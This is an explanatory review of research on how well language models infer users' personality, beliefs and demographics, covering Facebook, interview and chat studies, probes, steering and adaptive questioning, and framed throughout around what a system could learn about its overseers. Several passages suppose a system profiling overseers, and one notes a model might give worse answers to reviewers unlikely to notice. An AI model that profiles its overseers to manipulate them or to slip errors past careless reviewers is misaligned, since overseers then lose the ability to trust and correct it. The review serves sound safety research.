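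A single batch of 20 updates, or about 340 words, gave a substantial share of the final accuracy, and most correlations were close to their maximum well before 200 updates. For an overseer, the first few hundred words may therefore matter more than the next few thousand, at least if the later text is of the same kind.

Peters and Matz also had ratings from Facebook friends for 68 of the users. The friends' ratings correlated with the users' own at .30 on average, about the same as the models'. With only 68 people, the comparison is inconclusive, since a measured correlation of .30 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about .07 to .50. In a Czech experiment with 155 people, however, both the participants' partners and outside raters consistently did better than GPT-4, according to the summary in *Mind Reading or Misreading?* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2025).

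### Interviews, and why consistency is not accuracy

*Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025) used transcripts of spoken interviews instead of Facebook posts, which users choose to share, often to make an impression. In the interviews, 555 American adults talked about recent experiences such as stress at work or an illness, and 518 of them also completed the BFI-10 in the same session. The researchers asked three models (OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, Meta's Llama 3.3 and a version of DeepSeek) to score each person on every question and trait.

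The highest correlation for any single question was .27, for "tends to be lazy". For whole traits, GPT-4.1 mini reached .25 on conscientiousness, and no model exceeded .15 on any other trait. All three models had negative correlations on "outgoing, sociable", so the people they rated as more sociable tended to rate themselves as slightly less sociable. Telling the models to reason step by step did not help.

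The models' answers barely changed when the researchers repeated the test. On a scale where 1 means identical ratings, agreement across three runs was between .81 and 1.00 for the five traits. Agreement was 1.00 for conscientiousness, even though the models' ratings of that trait had a correlation of at most .25 with people's own scores. Repeating a test shows how much chance affects a model's answer, but it cannot reveal an error that the model makes every time.

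A later version of the study, *Benchmarking Personality Inference in Large Language Models Using Real-World Conversations* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025), contains an example of such an error. One participant talked about a week full of recruitment events, group activities and time with friends. The model rated this person's extraversion at 4.5 out of 5, while the participant's own score was 2.0. A model that takes one week for a lasting habit will make the same mistake however often it reads the transcript, because introverts can have busy weeks too.

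An overseer who gets the same personality profile from several models still has little evidence that it is accurate. Zhu and colleagues found that the three models agreed with one another fairly well on whole traits (.54 to .76 on the same kind of scale). They agreed most on neuroticism, where none of them came close to the participants' own scores. The models had presumably learned similar associations between ways of talking and personality, and those associations didn't hold for these participants.

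The original study also tested how the amount of text affects accuracy, using the first 100 words of each interview, the first 1,000 words, and the whole transcript, which averaged just under 3,000 words. With 100 words, most correlations were below .06 and the one for extraversion was negative. Correlations were highest with 1,000 words, reaching .22 for agreeableness and .21 for conscientiousness, and did not improve with the full transcript.

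Both ends of that comparison are uncertain. Each interview began with a neutral question about what the person had done the day before, so the 100-word version mostly described routine activities. A hundred words about an argument with a boss might reveal more. The full transcripts could also be slightly better or worse than the 1,000-word version, because a correlation measured on 518 people has a margin of error of nearly .09 either way. Still, the Facebook study also found that accuracy levels off early.

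### Training a model on people's scores

All of these models worked from instructions alone. A company with questionnaire scores for some of its users could instead train a model on those scores. Zhu and colleagues (2026) tried this with the same interviews, training GPT-4.1 mini on 80% of the participants and testing it on the rest, about 104 people.

The results were far better for some traits than for others. In the better of two training runs, the correlation was .72 for conscientiousness, or 87% of the estimated ceiling. In both runs, it was about .63 for agreeableness and .4 for neuroticism, but it varied from .17 to .39 for extraversion and was slightly negative for openness. GPT-5 mini, a newer model working from instructions alone, reached a correlation of .16 at best. *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* likewise reports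 that untrained models did worst on written answers to personality questions.

The .72 may partly reflect differences between groups of people rather than between individuals. The interviews came from five studies, of firefighters, people with multiple sclerosis, people recovering from injury or trauma, first-year students and other local adults. Each study asked different questions, so a trained model could easily tell which group a transcript belonged to and learn that group's average score. For group averages alone to produce an r of .72, they would have to account for about half of the variation in scores (.72² = .52). Real personality differences between groups such as firefighters and students are unlikely to be that large, but the studies may also have given or scored the questionnaire differently.

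Another result in the paper fits this explanation. A simpler method, a regression on numerical summaries of the transcripts, predicted conscientiousness better after training on 82 people (.58) than on all 414 (.48). Learning to recognize a firefighter should take fewer examples than learning subtle signs of personality. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a fixed setting in the regression may explain the lower score with more data. Scoring the trained model separately within each of the five groups would show how much it learned about individuals.

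### ChatGPT histories

Interviews and Facebook posts only approximate what people type to a chatbot. Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026), in *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, collected 62,090 actual ChatGPT conversations from 668 people, about 93 each. They sorted the conversations by topic and trained RoBERTa, a small language model that predates ChatGPT, to place each person at one of three levels on each trait.

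The classifiers did better than chance in several cases, but not all. The clearest result was for extraversion in conversations about relationships and personal reflection, where accuracy was 44% higher than the baseline in relative terms. For example, if the baseline were about 33%, accuracy would be 48%.

*AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds* (Desmarais, 2026), a news article, reports a more impressive accuracy of up to 61%. Agreeableness and emotional stability were the easiest traits to predict and conscientiousness the hardest, and longer chat histories gave better results. The 61% was the best result among many combinations of trait and topic, some of which would look good by luck. If most people fall in the middle level of a trait, guessing that level for everyone could also be nearly as accurate.

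The study shows that chat histories contain some information about personality, which a company with labelled data could extract. It doesn't show that ChatGPT draws the same conclusions while chatting. Most overseers also don't discuss their relationships with the system they supervise. If they only review code or rate answers, they probably reveal less, unless the system starts asking personal questions. *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (Peters, 2024) reports an average r of .12 for a chatbot acting as an ordinary assistant and .44 for one that encouraged people to talk about themselves.

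### Guessing "high" or "low"

Several groups have used a simpler test, in which the model only classifies a person as high or low on each trait. Popa, Cola and colleagues, in *How effective are Large Language Models (LLMs) at inferring people's personality*, tested GPT-4, Llama 3 and Mixtral on two standard collections, one of posts by 250 Facebook users and one of about 2,400 student essays. Across four sets of instructions, the best average accuracy was 56% on the Facebook posts and 58% on the essays.

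On the Facebook sample, every model did worse than always choosing the more common label for each trait, which would have been right 60% of the time on average. In that sample, 71% of people counted as high on openness and 61% as low on extraversion. The essay labels are split almost evenly, so the base rate there is close to 50%, and the best model, GPT-4, beat it by about seven percentage points.

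These Facebook users came from the same app as those in the study by Peters and Matz, but Popa and colleagues found correlations mostly below .1 instead of about .3. They had only about 40 updates per person and did not reduce noise in the model's guesses by averaging ratings over ten batches and three runs. These differences in method probably explain much of the disagreement. With 250 people, chance could also account for a difference of about .1.

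Di Cursi and colleagues tested GPT-4 and four small open models on the same two collections and on Reddit posts. None of the models was consistently reliable, and none beat the best older systems, which are right about 60% of the time. Longer instructions that described each trait led to fewer unusable answers, but the models then said too often that a trait was present. GPT-4 often refused to answer.

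Only 18% of the Reddit posts carried the label for high conscientiousness, so a model could be right 82% of the time on that trait by always answering that the label didn't apply. The posts were also very short, with a median of 25 words. In the simpler instructions, the models were told to judge the content of the text and not the person, which is a different task from inferring the author's personality, since a calm person can write an anxious post. This study is therefore weaker evidence of what models can infer than the interviews are.

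### Do these tests underestimate the models?

Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, got much better results without task-specific training. Seven commercial models scored people's personalities from their spontaneous streams of thought or daily video diaries. The models' scores agreed with self-reports about as well as, or better than, established benchmarks such as ratings by people who know the person. Averaging all seven models' scores worked best.

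The University of Michigan's press release, *Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell*, went further, announcing that the models often matched people's self-ratings better than friends or family do. But it also says that the study, of just over 160 people, did not test models against friends or family, so the comparison must be with figures from other research. Matching a friend is also a modest achievement if friends do no better than the .30 in the Facebook study.

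Some of the same researchers later published detailed figures for a related task. In *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries*, Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues (2026) asked 108 people to record a one-minute diary each day for two or three weeks. Six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, rated the transcripts for signs of mental-health problems, such as anxiety, withdrawal or impulsiveness. The models' averaged ratings correlated at .42 with the participants' own reports.

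| Test | Text | Words per person | Method | r, lowest to highest trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters and Matz | Facebook posts | 3,400 | GPT-4, instructions only | .26 to .33 |
| Zhu and colleagues, 2026 | Interviews | 3,000 | GPT-5 mini, instructions only | −.09 to .16 |
| Zhu and colleagues, 2026 | Interviews | 3,000 | GPT-4.1 mini, trained | −.14 to .72 |
| Ringwald and colleagues | Spoken diaries | 1,800 | Six models, instructions only | .32 to .61 |

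The diary figures have two advantages over the others. The statistical method separates a person's average from daily fluctuations, which removes some of the noise that lowers an ordinary correlation. Participants were also asked to describe the most significant event of their day, including how they behaved and felt, and the questionnaires covered the same 24 hours. Few people tell a chatbot that much about their feelings every day.

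Three things could explain why the interview results differ from the diary results. The first is the crudeness of the ten-question form, which can't explain much because dividing GPT-4.1 mini's .25 on conscientiousness by the ceiling of .83 raises it only to .30.

The models may also have been too weak. The interview studies used small or mid-sized models, while the diary study used larger ones. However, GPT-5 mini did no better on the interviews than the older GPT-4.1 mini, and GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 in the Facebook study was not statistically significant. Today's best models are far more capable and should be tested on the same interviews. So far, though, newer models have improved much less at this task than at mathematics or programming, probably in part because much of the missing information isn't in the text.

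The subject matter is the most convincing explanation. Interviewees answered set questions about stressful events, and the models wrongly inferred lasting traits from reactions to those events. The diarists chose what to write about, and two weeks of entries reduced the effect of any one bad day. If this is right, how much an overseer reveals depends more on whether they write about themselves, and on how many different days, than on how many words they write.

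### Reading a belief or guessing it from a stereotype

Beliefs raise a further problem, because many of them go along with where people live, how old they are and what they do. A model can guess a belief correctly without noticing anything that person wrote about it. Bayes' rule separates the two ways of being right:

odds of the belief, given the text = odds of the belief in the person's group × (chance that a believer in that group writes this text ÷ chance that a non-believer in that group does)

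The first factor is the stereotype, which is the same for everyone in the group. The second is what the model infers from what this particular person writes.

A model can seem to detect a person's religion when it has inferred only their country. Zaman and Garimella, who studied ChatGPT histories from Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, observe that such conversations routinely touch on belief, though the traits they tested were country, gender and age. About 96% of Pakistanis are Muslim, 84% of Brazilians are Christian and 80% of Indians are Hindu, while Nigerians are divided roughly evenly between Islam and Christianity. In a hypothetical test of religion with equal numbers of people from each country, a model that inferred only the country and named its largest religion would be right about 77% of the time, compared with about 40% for always answering "Muslim".

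The formula also shows who this harms. For a Pakistani, the starting odds are 24 to 1 in favor of Islam. The model should change its guess for a non-Muslim Pakistani only if a non-Muslim is more than 24 times as likely as a Muslim to write the same messages. For a Nigerian, the model can reach 80% confidence that the person is Muslim when a Muslim is only four times as likely as a Christian to write the messages. Zaman and Garimella describe the same pattern in their results, where the model exposes people who match its defaults and misjudges those who don't.

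The Facebook study helps test whether the models were only guessing from gender. In their own answers, women scored about 0.15 standard deviations higher than men on agreeableness (calculated from the published test statistics). In GPT-4's ratings, the gap was about 0.9 standard deviations. On neuroticism, women scored themselves clearly higher than men did, but the models' ratings showed no significant difference. The models' ratings were therefore badly wrong about how men and women differ. Peters and Matz also calculated the correlations separately for men and for women and found no significant change. A guess based on gender alone can't tell one woman from another, so most of the models' modest accuracy must have come from other information about each person.

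A test of beliefs should also remove the messages that state the belief, then score the model within groups that share a country, age and gender. Pagan and colleagues gave Claude single posts from X, and it beat the base rate on ideology by only four points. Their result doesn't separate inferences about politics from guesses about demographics, and the gain is small enough to have come from demographic guesses alone. A long conversation could reveal much more about someone's politics than one short post.

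Moral views are harder to score than religion or party, because most people have no label for them. Researchers have to use questionnaires, and the reliability ceiling then applies just as it does to personality. (Predicting someone's survey answers from their earlier answers is an easier task, because the person has already stated some of their views.)

The difference between reading an overseer and stereotyping them matters in practice because a stereotype is most likely to be wrong when the overseer's views are unusual for their group. A system can predict the politics of an overseer who is a software engineer in San Francisco from the job and the city, and will often be right, but it would make the same prediction about most of the overseer's colleagues.

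## Reading what a model has inferred about its user

In ordinary use, a model may guess a user's traits and act on the guess without being asked, unlike in the tests so far, where a researcher asked for a guess and scored it. *From Victorian trains to chatbots, via high-dimensional geometry* (Viégas and Wattenberg, 2024) shows a chat in Portuguese, where adjectives take the gender of the person they describe. ChatGPT used masculine forms for the user until the user mentioned wearing a dress, then switched to feminine ones.

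A model's representation of the person it is talking to is called its user model, and researchers often call a single guess in it a belief. A belief here is an internal state that leads the model to give one answer rather than another, and the term doesn't imply consciousness. A wrong belief matters as much as a right one because both shape the model's answers. The score for how often the belief matches the person is easy to confuse with the score for how often a method reads the belief correctly.

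### Asking, probing and watching behavior

The simplest way to find out what a model has inferred about its user is to ask it. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested this with Llama 2, an open model from 2023. The researchers gave it conversations full of clues about the user's gender, then added a message in which the user asked what gender the model thought they were. Llama 2 was right 10% of the time, because it refused to guess in 88% of the conversations. When the researchers started its reply with "I think the gender of this user is", it was right 86% of the time. In one conversation that they examined layer by layer, the middle layers already favored the correct gender, and the last two layers replaced it with something noncommittal. A model's refusal to guess therefore doesn't show that it has inferred nothing.

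A linear probe skips the reply and reads the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Each layer of this version of Llama 2 produces 5,120 numbers for every word or piece of a word. The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum to a probability:

P(the user is a woman) = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₅₁₂₀x₅₁₂₀)

Here x₁ to x₅₁₂₀ are the activations, w₁ to w₅₁₂₀ are the weights, and σ is a function that turns any input into a number between 0 and 1. Researchers set the weights using conversations in which they know the user's trait. Because a probe is so simple, its success suggests that the model has already extracted the trait from the text. Probing requires access to the activations, so only the developer can probe a closed model such as ChatGPT.

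The remaining method, which anyone can use, is to infer the belief from what the model does next. In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, a report from the research organization Transluce, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) add a follow-up question whose answer depends on the trait. If the user asks where to renew a driver's license and the model names an office in Tokyo, it has assumed that the user lives in Japan. The researchers collect several answers, have another model judge what each one assumes about the user, and call the average of these judgments the model's revealed belief.

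A follow-up question can also create the inference it is supposed to reveal. When Choi and colleagues asked versions of Llama 3.1 to write a story about the user, the main character was almost always female. They looked for questions that did not push the model toward one answer, but found none for most traits in real conversations.

### Probes on invented conversations

Few real chats come with reliable facts about the user, so Chen and colleagues used GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to generate 13,900 conversations, each with a user of a given age group, gender, education level or socioeconomic status. They trained probes on 80% of the conversations and tested them on the rest.

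The researchers trained two kinds of probe. They applied the reading probes to a conversation after adding the sentence "I think the [trait] of this user is", and the control probes to the end of the user's last message, just before the model replies. A reading probe shows what the model can infer when the added sentence prompts it to guess. A control probe comes closer to showing what the model has already represented when it answers an ordinary message.

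Both kinds scored above 90% on every trait. But Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, argues that a probe's score means little until we know how well someone could predict the trait without the model. Garg trained a classifier on the same conversations without a language model, using only the frequencies of words, word pairs and short strings of letters.

| Trait | Number of options | Reading probe | Control probe | Garg's wording-only classifier |
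|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 4 | 98% | 96% | 98% |
| Gender | 2 | 94% | 91% | 92% |
| Education | 3 | 96% | 93% | 97% |
| Socioeconomic status | 3 | 97% | 95% | 96% |

The wording-only classifier did about as well as the reading probes and slightly better than the control probes. The reading probe's two-point lead on gender amounts to about ten of the 480 test conversations, which is within the margin of error.

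Chen and colleagues had told the chatbots to make each invented user's traits show, for example in how users referred to themselves or their partners, and some of these users mentioned their diplomas. The classifier also learned patterns specific to the chatbot that wrote the text. When Garg trained it on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama 2's, its accuracy fell to 88% for age, 90% for socioeconomic status and 76% for gender.

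Given this reanalysis, the 94–98% probe accuracy is no longer evidence that Llama 2 has a user model. As Garg points out, the reanalysis doesn't show that Llama 2 lacks one. If the words in a conversation reveal the user's traits, a probe will succeed whether the model has inferred those traits or only represents the words.

Chen and colleagues' other results are harder to explain by wording alone. They applied the same probes, without further training, to five comments from each of 3,044 Reddit users who had tagged their own gender. The reading probe scored 85% and the control probe 70%, averaged over the accuracy for men and for women, so guessing would score 50%. Garg's classifier fell to 76% on gender when it moved from text invented by one chatbot to text invented by another, so it would probably score below 85% on Reddit, though this would need testing. The control probe's lower score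 may mean that the model represents less about a user when nothing prompts it to guess. Chen and colleagues suggest instead that the control probe scored lower because it had not been trained on this kind of message.

Viégas and Wattenberg, two of Chen's co-authors, tested whether the probe for socioeconomic status responds to the user's status or only to mentions of expensive things. They compared "I have a Rolls Royce" with "George told me his friend has a Rolls Royce", and repeated the comparison with cars at a range of prices, starting with Kia. They took the results as evidence that the model represents the user's status and not just the price of the car mentioned.

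A further test changes the activations to see whether the answers change. To steer a model toward a trait, researchers add a multiple of the probe's weights to its activations:

new activations = old activations + N × probe weights

Chen and colleagues chose 30 questions for each trait, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. They generated one answer to each question while steering Llama 2 toward, for example, "female" and another while steering it toward "male", then asked GPT-4 which answer suited which user. GPT-4 matched them correctly for 93–100% of the questions with steering by control probes and 80–93% with steering by reading probes, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

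Steering changed the model's factual statements as well as its tone. When asked how to get from Boston to Hawaii, Llama 2 mentioned direct flights, but when steered toward low socioeconomic status, it said there were none. A classifier based only on wording can't produce such effects, so Garg's reanalysis doesn't undermine this evidence. However, the researchers chose the strength of the steering, and a model's own guess about its user in an ordinary chat may be much weaker and affect its answers less.

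### The trial with nineteen people

Chen and colleagues also built a dashboard that showed the probes' readings during a live chat. Such a dashboard could serve as a safeguard. Nineteen people used the system to get advice on a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. The probes became more accurate as the conversations went on, and after six rounds their accuracy averaged 78% across age, gender and education.

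That accuracy was below the base rate. All nineteen people had at least a college degree, which put them in the top education category. Nearly all were under 35 and the rest were presumably under 65, so they all counted as "adults". Eleven were women. Always guessing "adult woman with a college education" would have been right for 100% of people on education, 100% on age and 58% on gender, an average of 86%.

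The probes had no information about who had signed up, so their 78% accuracy is some evidence that they can infer users' traits. But accuracy may have risen mostly because the readings settled on "adult" and "college-educated" as people wrote more, which would not help a system tell one overseer from another. The dashboard also started with every trait "unknown", so accuracy had to rise from a low level. Few people chatted for long, and only six of the eleven women went beyond four rounds. The curve is therefore weak evidence of how many rounds a model needs to infer a user's traits.

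Accuracy averaged 70% for men and 59% for women over all rounds. The probes classified three of the six women with longer chats as men. One had asked for camping ideas, another had said she owned no dresses, and the third had mentioned enjoying outdoor activities. The probes also classified the first two as having little schooling.

Although these readings were wrong about the user, they often reflected what the model had inferred. The dashboard labeled one man female, and the model suggested that he wear dresses, although he had said nothing about his gender. Three participants found that they got longer or more detailed answers after setting their gender to male. The study had nineteen participants, so these are anecdotes, but they fit the steering results.

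### Real conversations

Choi and colleagues ran their tests on real chats from PRISM, a collection of conversations between chatbots and people from 75 countries who also filled in a survey about themselves. They trained a decoder instead of a probe for each trait. The decoder is a copy of the language model that takes in another copy's activations and answers questions about them in plain language, such as "What does the model think the user's gender is?" They trained it on tens of thousands of invented examples, keeping only those in which the model's behavior showed that it had inferred the trait.

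The decoder identified the user's gender correctly in 61% of conversations with the smaller of two Llama 3.1 models, compared with 56% when the researchers asked the model directly. If men and women are equally common and equally easy to identify, 61% accuracy corresponds to about 0.04 bits of information, so the decoder found very little in the model about these users' gender.

The decoder's answer matched the model's revealed belief more often, in 73% of conversations. This is the better measure of the decoder, which is meant to report what the model assumes, even when the model is mistaken. The decoder also did better on this measure than a linear probe trained on users' true gender. Such a probe learns to detect anything in the activations that correlates with gender, whether or not the model uses it. Training a probe on the model's behavior is therefore a better way to find out what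 the model assumes about people than training it on their true traits.

The 73% agreement applies to a favorable selection of conversations. Choi and colleagues measured revealed belief by asking the model for a Wikipedia-style summary box about the user and for an obituary, and they kept a conversation only if both implied the same gender. The agreement should also be compared with its own base rate, because the model may have assumed that most users were men.

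Asking directly worked much worse with the larger model, which has 70 billion parameters. The model gave the right gender in 26% of conversations when it answered in its own words and in 6% when it was offered a list of options. Scores that low mean that it mostly declined to choose "male" or "female". These results support Choi and colleagues' suggestion that asking may become less reliable as models become more capable. The decoder scored 47%, but the base rate for gender in PRISM is about 50%, so its score doesn't show that it read the larger model well.

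Reading a belief is also easier than finding the part of the model that acts on it. Decoders that read a single middle layer were about as accurate as those that read every layer. But when the researchers used the single-layer decoders to work out how to change the activations, the model's behavior changed much less. They had more success with small groups of neurons. Adjusting 14 neurons made the model more likely to assume that the user was French, and the decoder's answers changed to match, although its training had included no such adjustments. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) looks for such neurons in a similar test, in which a user who mentions lifting heavy weights asks for a Wikipedia summary box. It describes its dataset as "relatively contrived", since the dataset forces the model to state a guess.

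*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, September 2026) shows how poorly probes trained on invented examples can work on natural conversations. It studied three open models and 13 traits, including a user's trust in AI. Probes trained on messages with an inserted clue about the user had an F1 of 0.98 or 0.99 on similar messages, but only 0.39 to 0.43 on natural conversations. Probes trained on natural conversations scored 0.70 to 0.72 on the same test. The correct answers in this test were the models' own replies to multiple-choice questions about the user, so the scores don't measure whether the models were right about the user.

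Holmov and colleagues also looked for a part of the activations that carries the belief and nothing else. They used two copies of a model. One saw the conversation, and the other saw only a question about the user. They compressed the first copy's activations h into 128 numbers, v, and added these to the activations of the second:

v = A × h

new activations of the second copy = old activations + B × v

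The researchers then adjusted the tables of weights A and B until the second copy gave the same answers about the user as the model did after reading the conversation. Since the second copy was not given the conversation, all its information about the user had to come through the 128 numbers.

Editing those numbers changed 78% of Llama 3.1's answers about the chosen trait. Steering the original activations with the same strength changed 21%, and steering in a random direction changed 13%. But the edit also changed 37% of the answers about other traits. The model's representations of gender, income and education seem to be entangled, so correcting one wrong inference may introduce others.

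### Stereotypes as cues

To find out which cues a model relies on, researchers have to control what the user says. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) built 14,000 conversations from templates such as "I often eat {}, it's my favorite food." Over six rounds, the user mentioned either neutral things, such as bread, or foods (such as miso soup), drinks, hobbies and character traits that stereotypes link to one group.

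They trained their probes only on opening messages in which users either stated a trait or said nothing about it. This largely answers Garg's objection, because a classifier trained only on the wording of messages in which people say they are Asian cannot learn that miso soup is a clue. The connection must come from the language model.

In Google's Gemma 2, the probe classified the user as Asian in 7.4% of neutral conversations and in 98.8% of those with stereotypically Asian content. In Llama 3.1, the same cues raised the figure only from zero to 24.6%.

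When users asked directly, with questions such as "What is my race?", no model named the stereotyped group in more than 2% of conversations. But when a user who had mentioned stereotypically Asian things asked for a story about attending a festival "from my culture", Llama 3.1 described Korean street food and K-pop.

Stating a trait did not always correct the guess. When users gave their gender at the start and then mentioned interests that stereotypes link to another gender, the probe read the wrong gender in Llama 3.1 up to 38.6% of the time. Stereotypes affected Gemma 2 more. For several groups, including users who said they were white, the probe chose the group that the stereotypes suggested in 56–74% of conversations and the stated group in only 24–39%. An overseer who tells a model the truth about themselves therefore can't assume that it will keep using that information.

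### Topics as cues

Real people rarely mention six stereotypes in a row, so Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) went back to PRISM in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*. They asked Kimi K2.6, a large open model released in 2026, to guess seven traits from single conversations. It beat the base rate on only two: gender (59% against 50%) and proficiency in English (70% against 59%). It was right about education 33% of the time, against a base rate of 60%. It guessed "male", "18–34 years old" and "native speaker" too often.

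Linear probes on two smaller models did little better. The researchers switched off Kimi's reasoning mode to save computing costs, so the best current models could probably infer more. Still, many overseers would at first give a system one conversation that isn't about the user, and this result suggests that such a conversation reveals little about their demographics.

The conversations still changed the models' advice. The researchers added questions about salaries, benefits, medicine, law and politics to the end of each conversation, using 50 questions per subject. The average salary a model told the user to ask for differed by up to $20,000 between conversations. Where the recommended salaries differed significantly between demographic groups, the gap between the highest and lowest groups averaged only $360.

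Most of the predictable variation came from the topic of the user's conversations. Conversations about luxury travel raised the recommended salary, and those about tight budgets or looking for work lowered it. With Google's Gemma 3, the recommendations differed by about $1,680 on average between two people who had discussed different topics, whether or not they belonged to the same group, and by about $1,500 between two people who had discussed the same topic.

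A model can treat groups differently without inferring who belongs to them. Younger people in PRISM talked about job searches more often, and mentioning a job search lowers the salary the model recommends, so younger people received slightly lower recommendations on average.

This is a problem for anyone who infers a model's beliefs from its behavior. A low salary recommendation could look like a belief that the user is young or poor when the model is only carrying over the earlier topic. Researchers can address this by comparing users who discussed the same topic. They can also change the model's internal representation of the trait, without changing the conversation, and see whether the advice changes. Choi and colleagues require this second kind of test before they count a reading as part of the user model.

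The model's most important belief for an overseer to know about may be one that none of these experiments measured, such as whether the reviewer checks code before approving it. Choi and colleagues warn that a model that tracks what users know could give worse answers to those unlikely to notice. A developer could test for this by giving a model the same task after conversations with careful and careless reviewers on the same subject, then counting its errors.

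## Testing a system that chooses its own questions

In the tests so far, a model could use only what the person happened to write. Someone who only asks for help with code may never mention anything about how sociable they are, even in a long conversation. A system that can ask questions can bring up the weekend, ask for details if the answer is vague, and move on once it has enough information. This is called adaptive questioning, because each question depends on the answers so far.

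There is reason to expect a large effect, because much of the useful evidence in the long Reddit histories came from a small share of the comments.

### Fifteen rounds with three kinds of chatbot

Peters and two colleagues at Columbia University, Moran Cerf and Sandra Matz, measured the effect directly. In February 2024, they had 566 American adults chat with GPT-4 for 15 rounds each. They randomly gave the chatbot one of three roles: working out the person's Big Five traits during a natural conversation, getting acquainted with the person, or acting as a helpful assistant. They also told about half of the people to chat as they would with someone they had just met, and the rest to use the chatbot as they normally would. That made six groups of about 94 people each.

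Everyone then filled in a 60-question personality test. GPT-4 rated each person's traits from the transcript three times, and the researchers averaged the ratings. The table shows how closely the ratings followed the test scores, averaged over the two instructions to users.

| Trait | r, seeking personality | r, getting acquainted | r, assisting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | .41 | .24 | .11 |
| Conscientiousness | .35 | .15 | .03 |
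| Extraversion | .54 | .19 | .09 |
| Agreeableness | .36 | .27 | .20 |
| Neuroticism | .55 | .24 | .16 |
| Average | .443 | .218 | .117 |

An r of .443 means guessing correctly whether a person is above or below average about 65% of the time, compared with 54% for an r of .117. The difference looks larger in bits. Summed over the five traits, the guesses carried about 0.8 bits when the chatbot was seeking personality information and 0.06 when it was only assisting.

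Asking helped most with extraversion and neuroticism and least with agreeableness. One plausible reason is that people show how polite and cooperative they are in any exchange, even a request for a recipe, but rarely bring up their social life or their worries unless asked. With about 190 people per role, any single correlation in the table could be off by .1 or more, so the ranking of the traits is uncertain.

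The number of rounds was fixed, so every chatbot got 15 replies, which makes the comparison much more informative. If people could have stopped whenever they liked, they might have talked longest to the chatbot they enjoyed most, and its guesses might have been better only because it had more replies. Random assignment made the groups alike on average, and the same model scored every transcript in the same way. The gap between .117 and .443 must therefore come almost entirely from what the chatbot said.

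Part of the gain may come from longer replies, since people could write as much as they liked and a question about someone's childhood probably gets a longer answer than an offer of help. The experiment also can't separate the effect of asking personal questions from the effect of adapting them to each person, so a fixed list of 15 personal questions might have worked just as well.

The instructions to users made no significant difference. When the chatbot was seeking personality information, the average r was .438 for people told to have a conversation and .448 for people told to use it as they normally would. A system may therefore be able to get personality information from someone who came to it only for help. But the researchers had told participants that they could use only responses from people who engaged in a meaningful way. This gave participants a reason to answer personal questions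 that an overseer with work to finish could ignore.

People rated the chatbot that was assessing them about as pleasant as the one that was getting to know them (5.8 and 6.0 on a seven-point scale), and about as natural, engaging and humanlike. They rated the assistant lower on most points. An overseer therefore can't rely on an assessment feeling wrong to the person being assessed. However, none of the rating questions asked whether the chatbot seemed to be assessing them, so some people may have noticed.

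GPT-4 was better at ranking people than at judging their actual trait levels. On a five-point scale, its ratings across all the groups were too low for every trait, by about 0.4 points for openness and 1.6 points for neuroticism. The correlations don't reflect this error, but a system that acted on the raw ratings would often mistake anxious people for calm ones.

Peters considers these figures a lower bound, because the instructions were simple and the conversations short. GPT-4 is also old now, and a current model would probably ask better questions.

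### Guided chats and two-hour interviews

In a longer and more structured study at the University of Tartu in Estonia, Matšenas, Lello and colleagues (2026, *Can LLMs Assess Personality?*) had 33 people hold 20 short conversations each with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Every conversation opened with a prepared question about everyday life, such as one about something important the person had to get done that week. The model then asked follow-up questions until it had enough information or the person had sent ten messages. A second model scored all 20 transcripts together.

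The correlations with a 50-question personality test ranged from .38 for agreeableness to .58 for extraversion. The average was .46, almost the same as the .44 in the Columbia experiment, although each person sent between 20 and 200 messages instead of 15. The researchers had hoped to recruit 100 people, and the sample of 33 is too small to show whether the extra conversation helped. The 95% confidence interval runs from about .04 to .64 for agreeableness and from .30 to .77 for extraversion, so even the order of the traits could be due to chance.

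The study had no control group that chatted without personal questions, so it can't show how much the questions contributed. The participants also knew the study's purpose. Matšenas and colleagues call the chat and questionnaire scores statistically equivalent for three traits, but their test compared only the averages. A model that gave everyone the group's average score would pass that test without distinguishing between participants.

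Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI interview 1,052 American adults by voice for about two hours each. The interviewer followed a script that other researchers had written for a national study, with 99 questions about people's life stories and views. It added about 82 follow-up questions per person and kept notes on what it had inferred. For example, if someone mentioned enjoying nature as a child in New Hampshire, it might ask which trails they had liked, but if someone said they were a dentist, it moved on. Participants spoke an average of about 6,500 words.

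Claude Opus 5.5 then used each transcript to predict the person's answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances. The researchers had removed survey questions that nearly repeated an interview question.

| Basis for the prediction | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| The commonest answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| The person's own short self-description | 59.7% |
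| Age, gender, race and politics | 60.4% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Predictions based on the interview had an accuracy halfway between the base rate and people's own consistency. The paragraphs people wrote about themselves hardly helped, perhaps because they were so short or because people didn't think to mention what mattered.

For the Big Five, Park and colleagues report an r of .83, which seems far better than the .44 in the Columbia experiment. However, the two figures measure different things. The .83 comes from taking one person at a time and correlating the five predicted trait scores with the five measured ones. Most people rate themselves as more agreeable than neurotic, so a model can score well by guessing a typical profile for everyone, and demographics alone gave .73. When the researchers correlated scores across people,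 as Peters did, the r was .56. (The Tartu paper cites .95 as the simulations' score, but that is how closely people's own answers agreed two weeks apart.)

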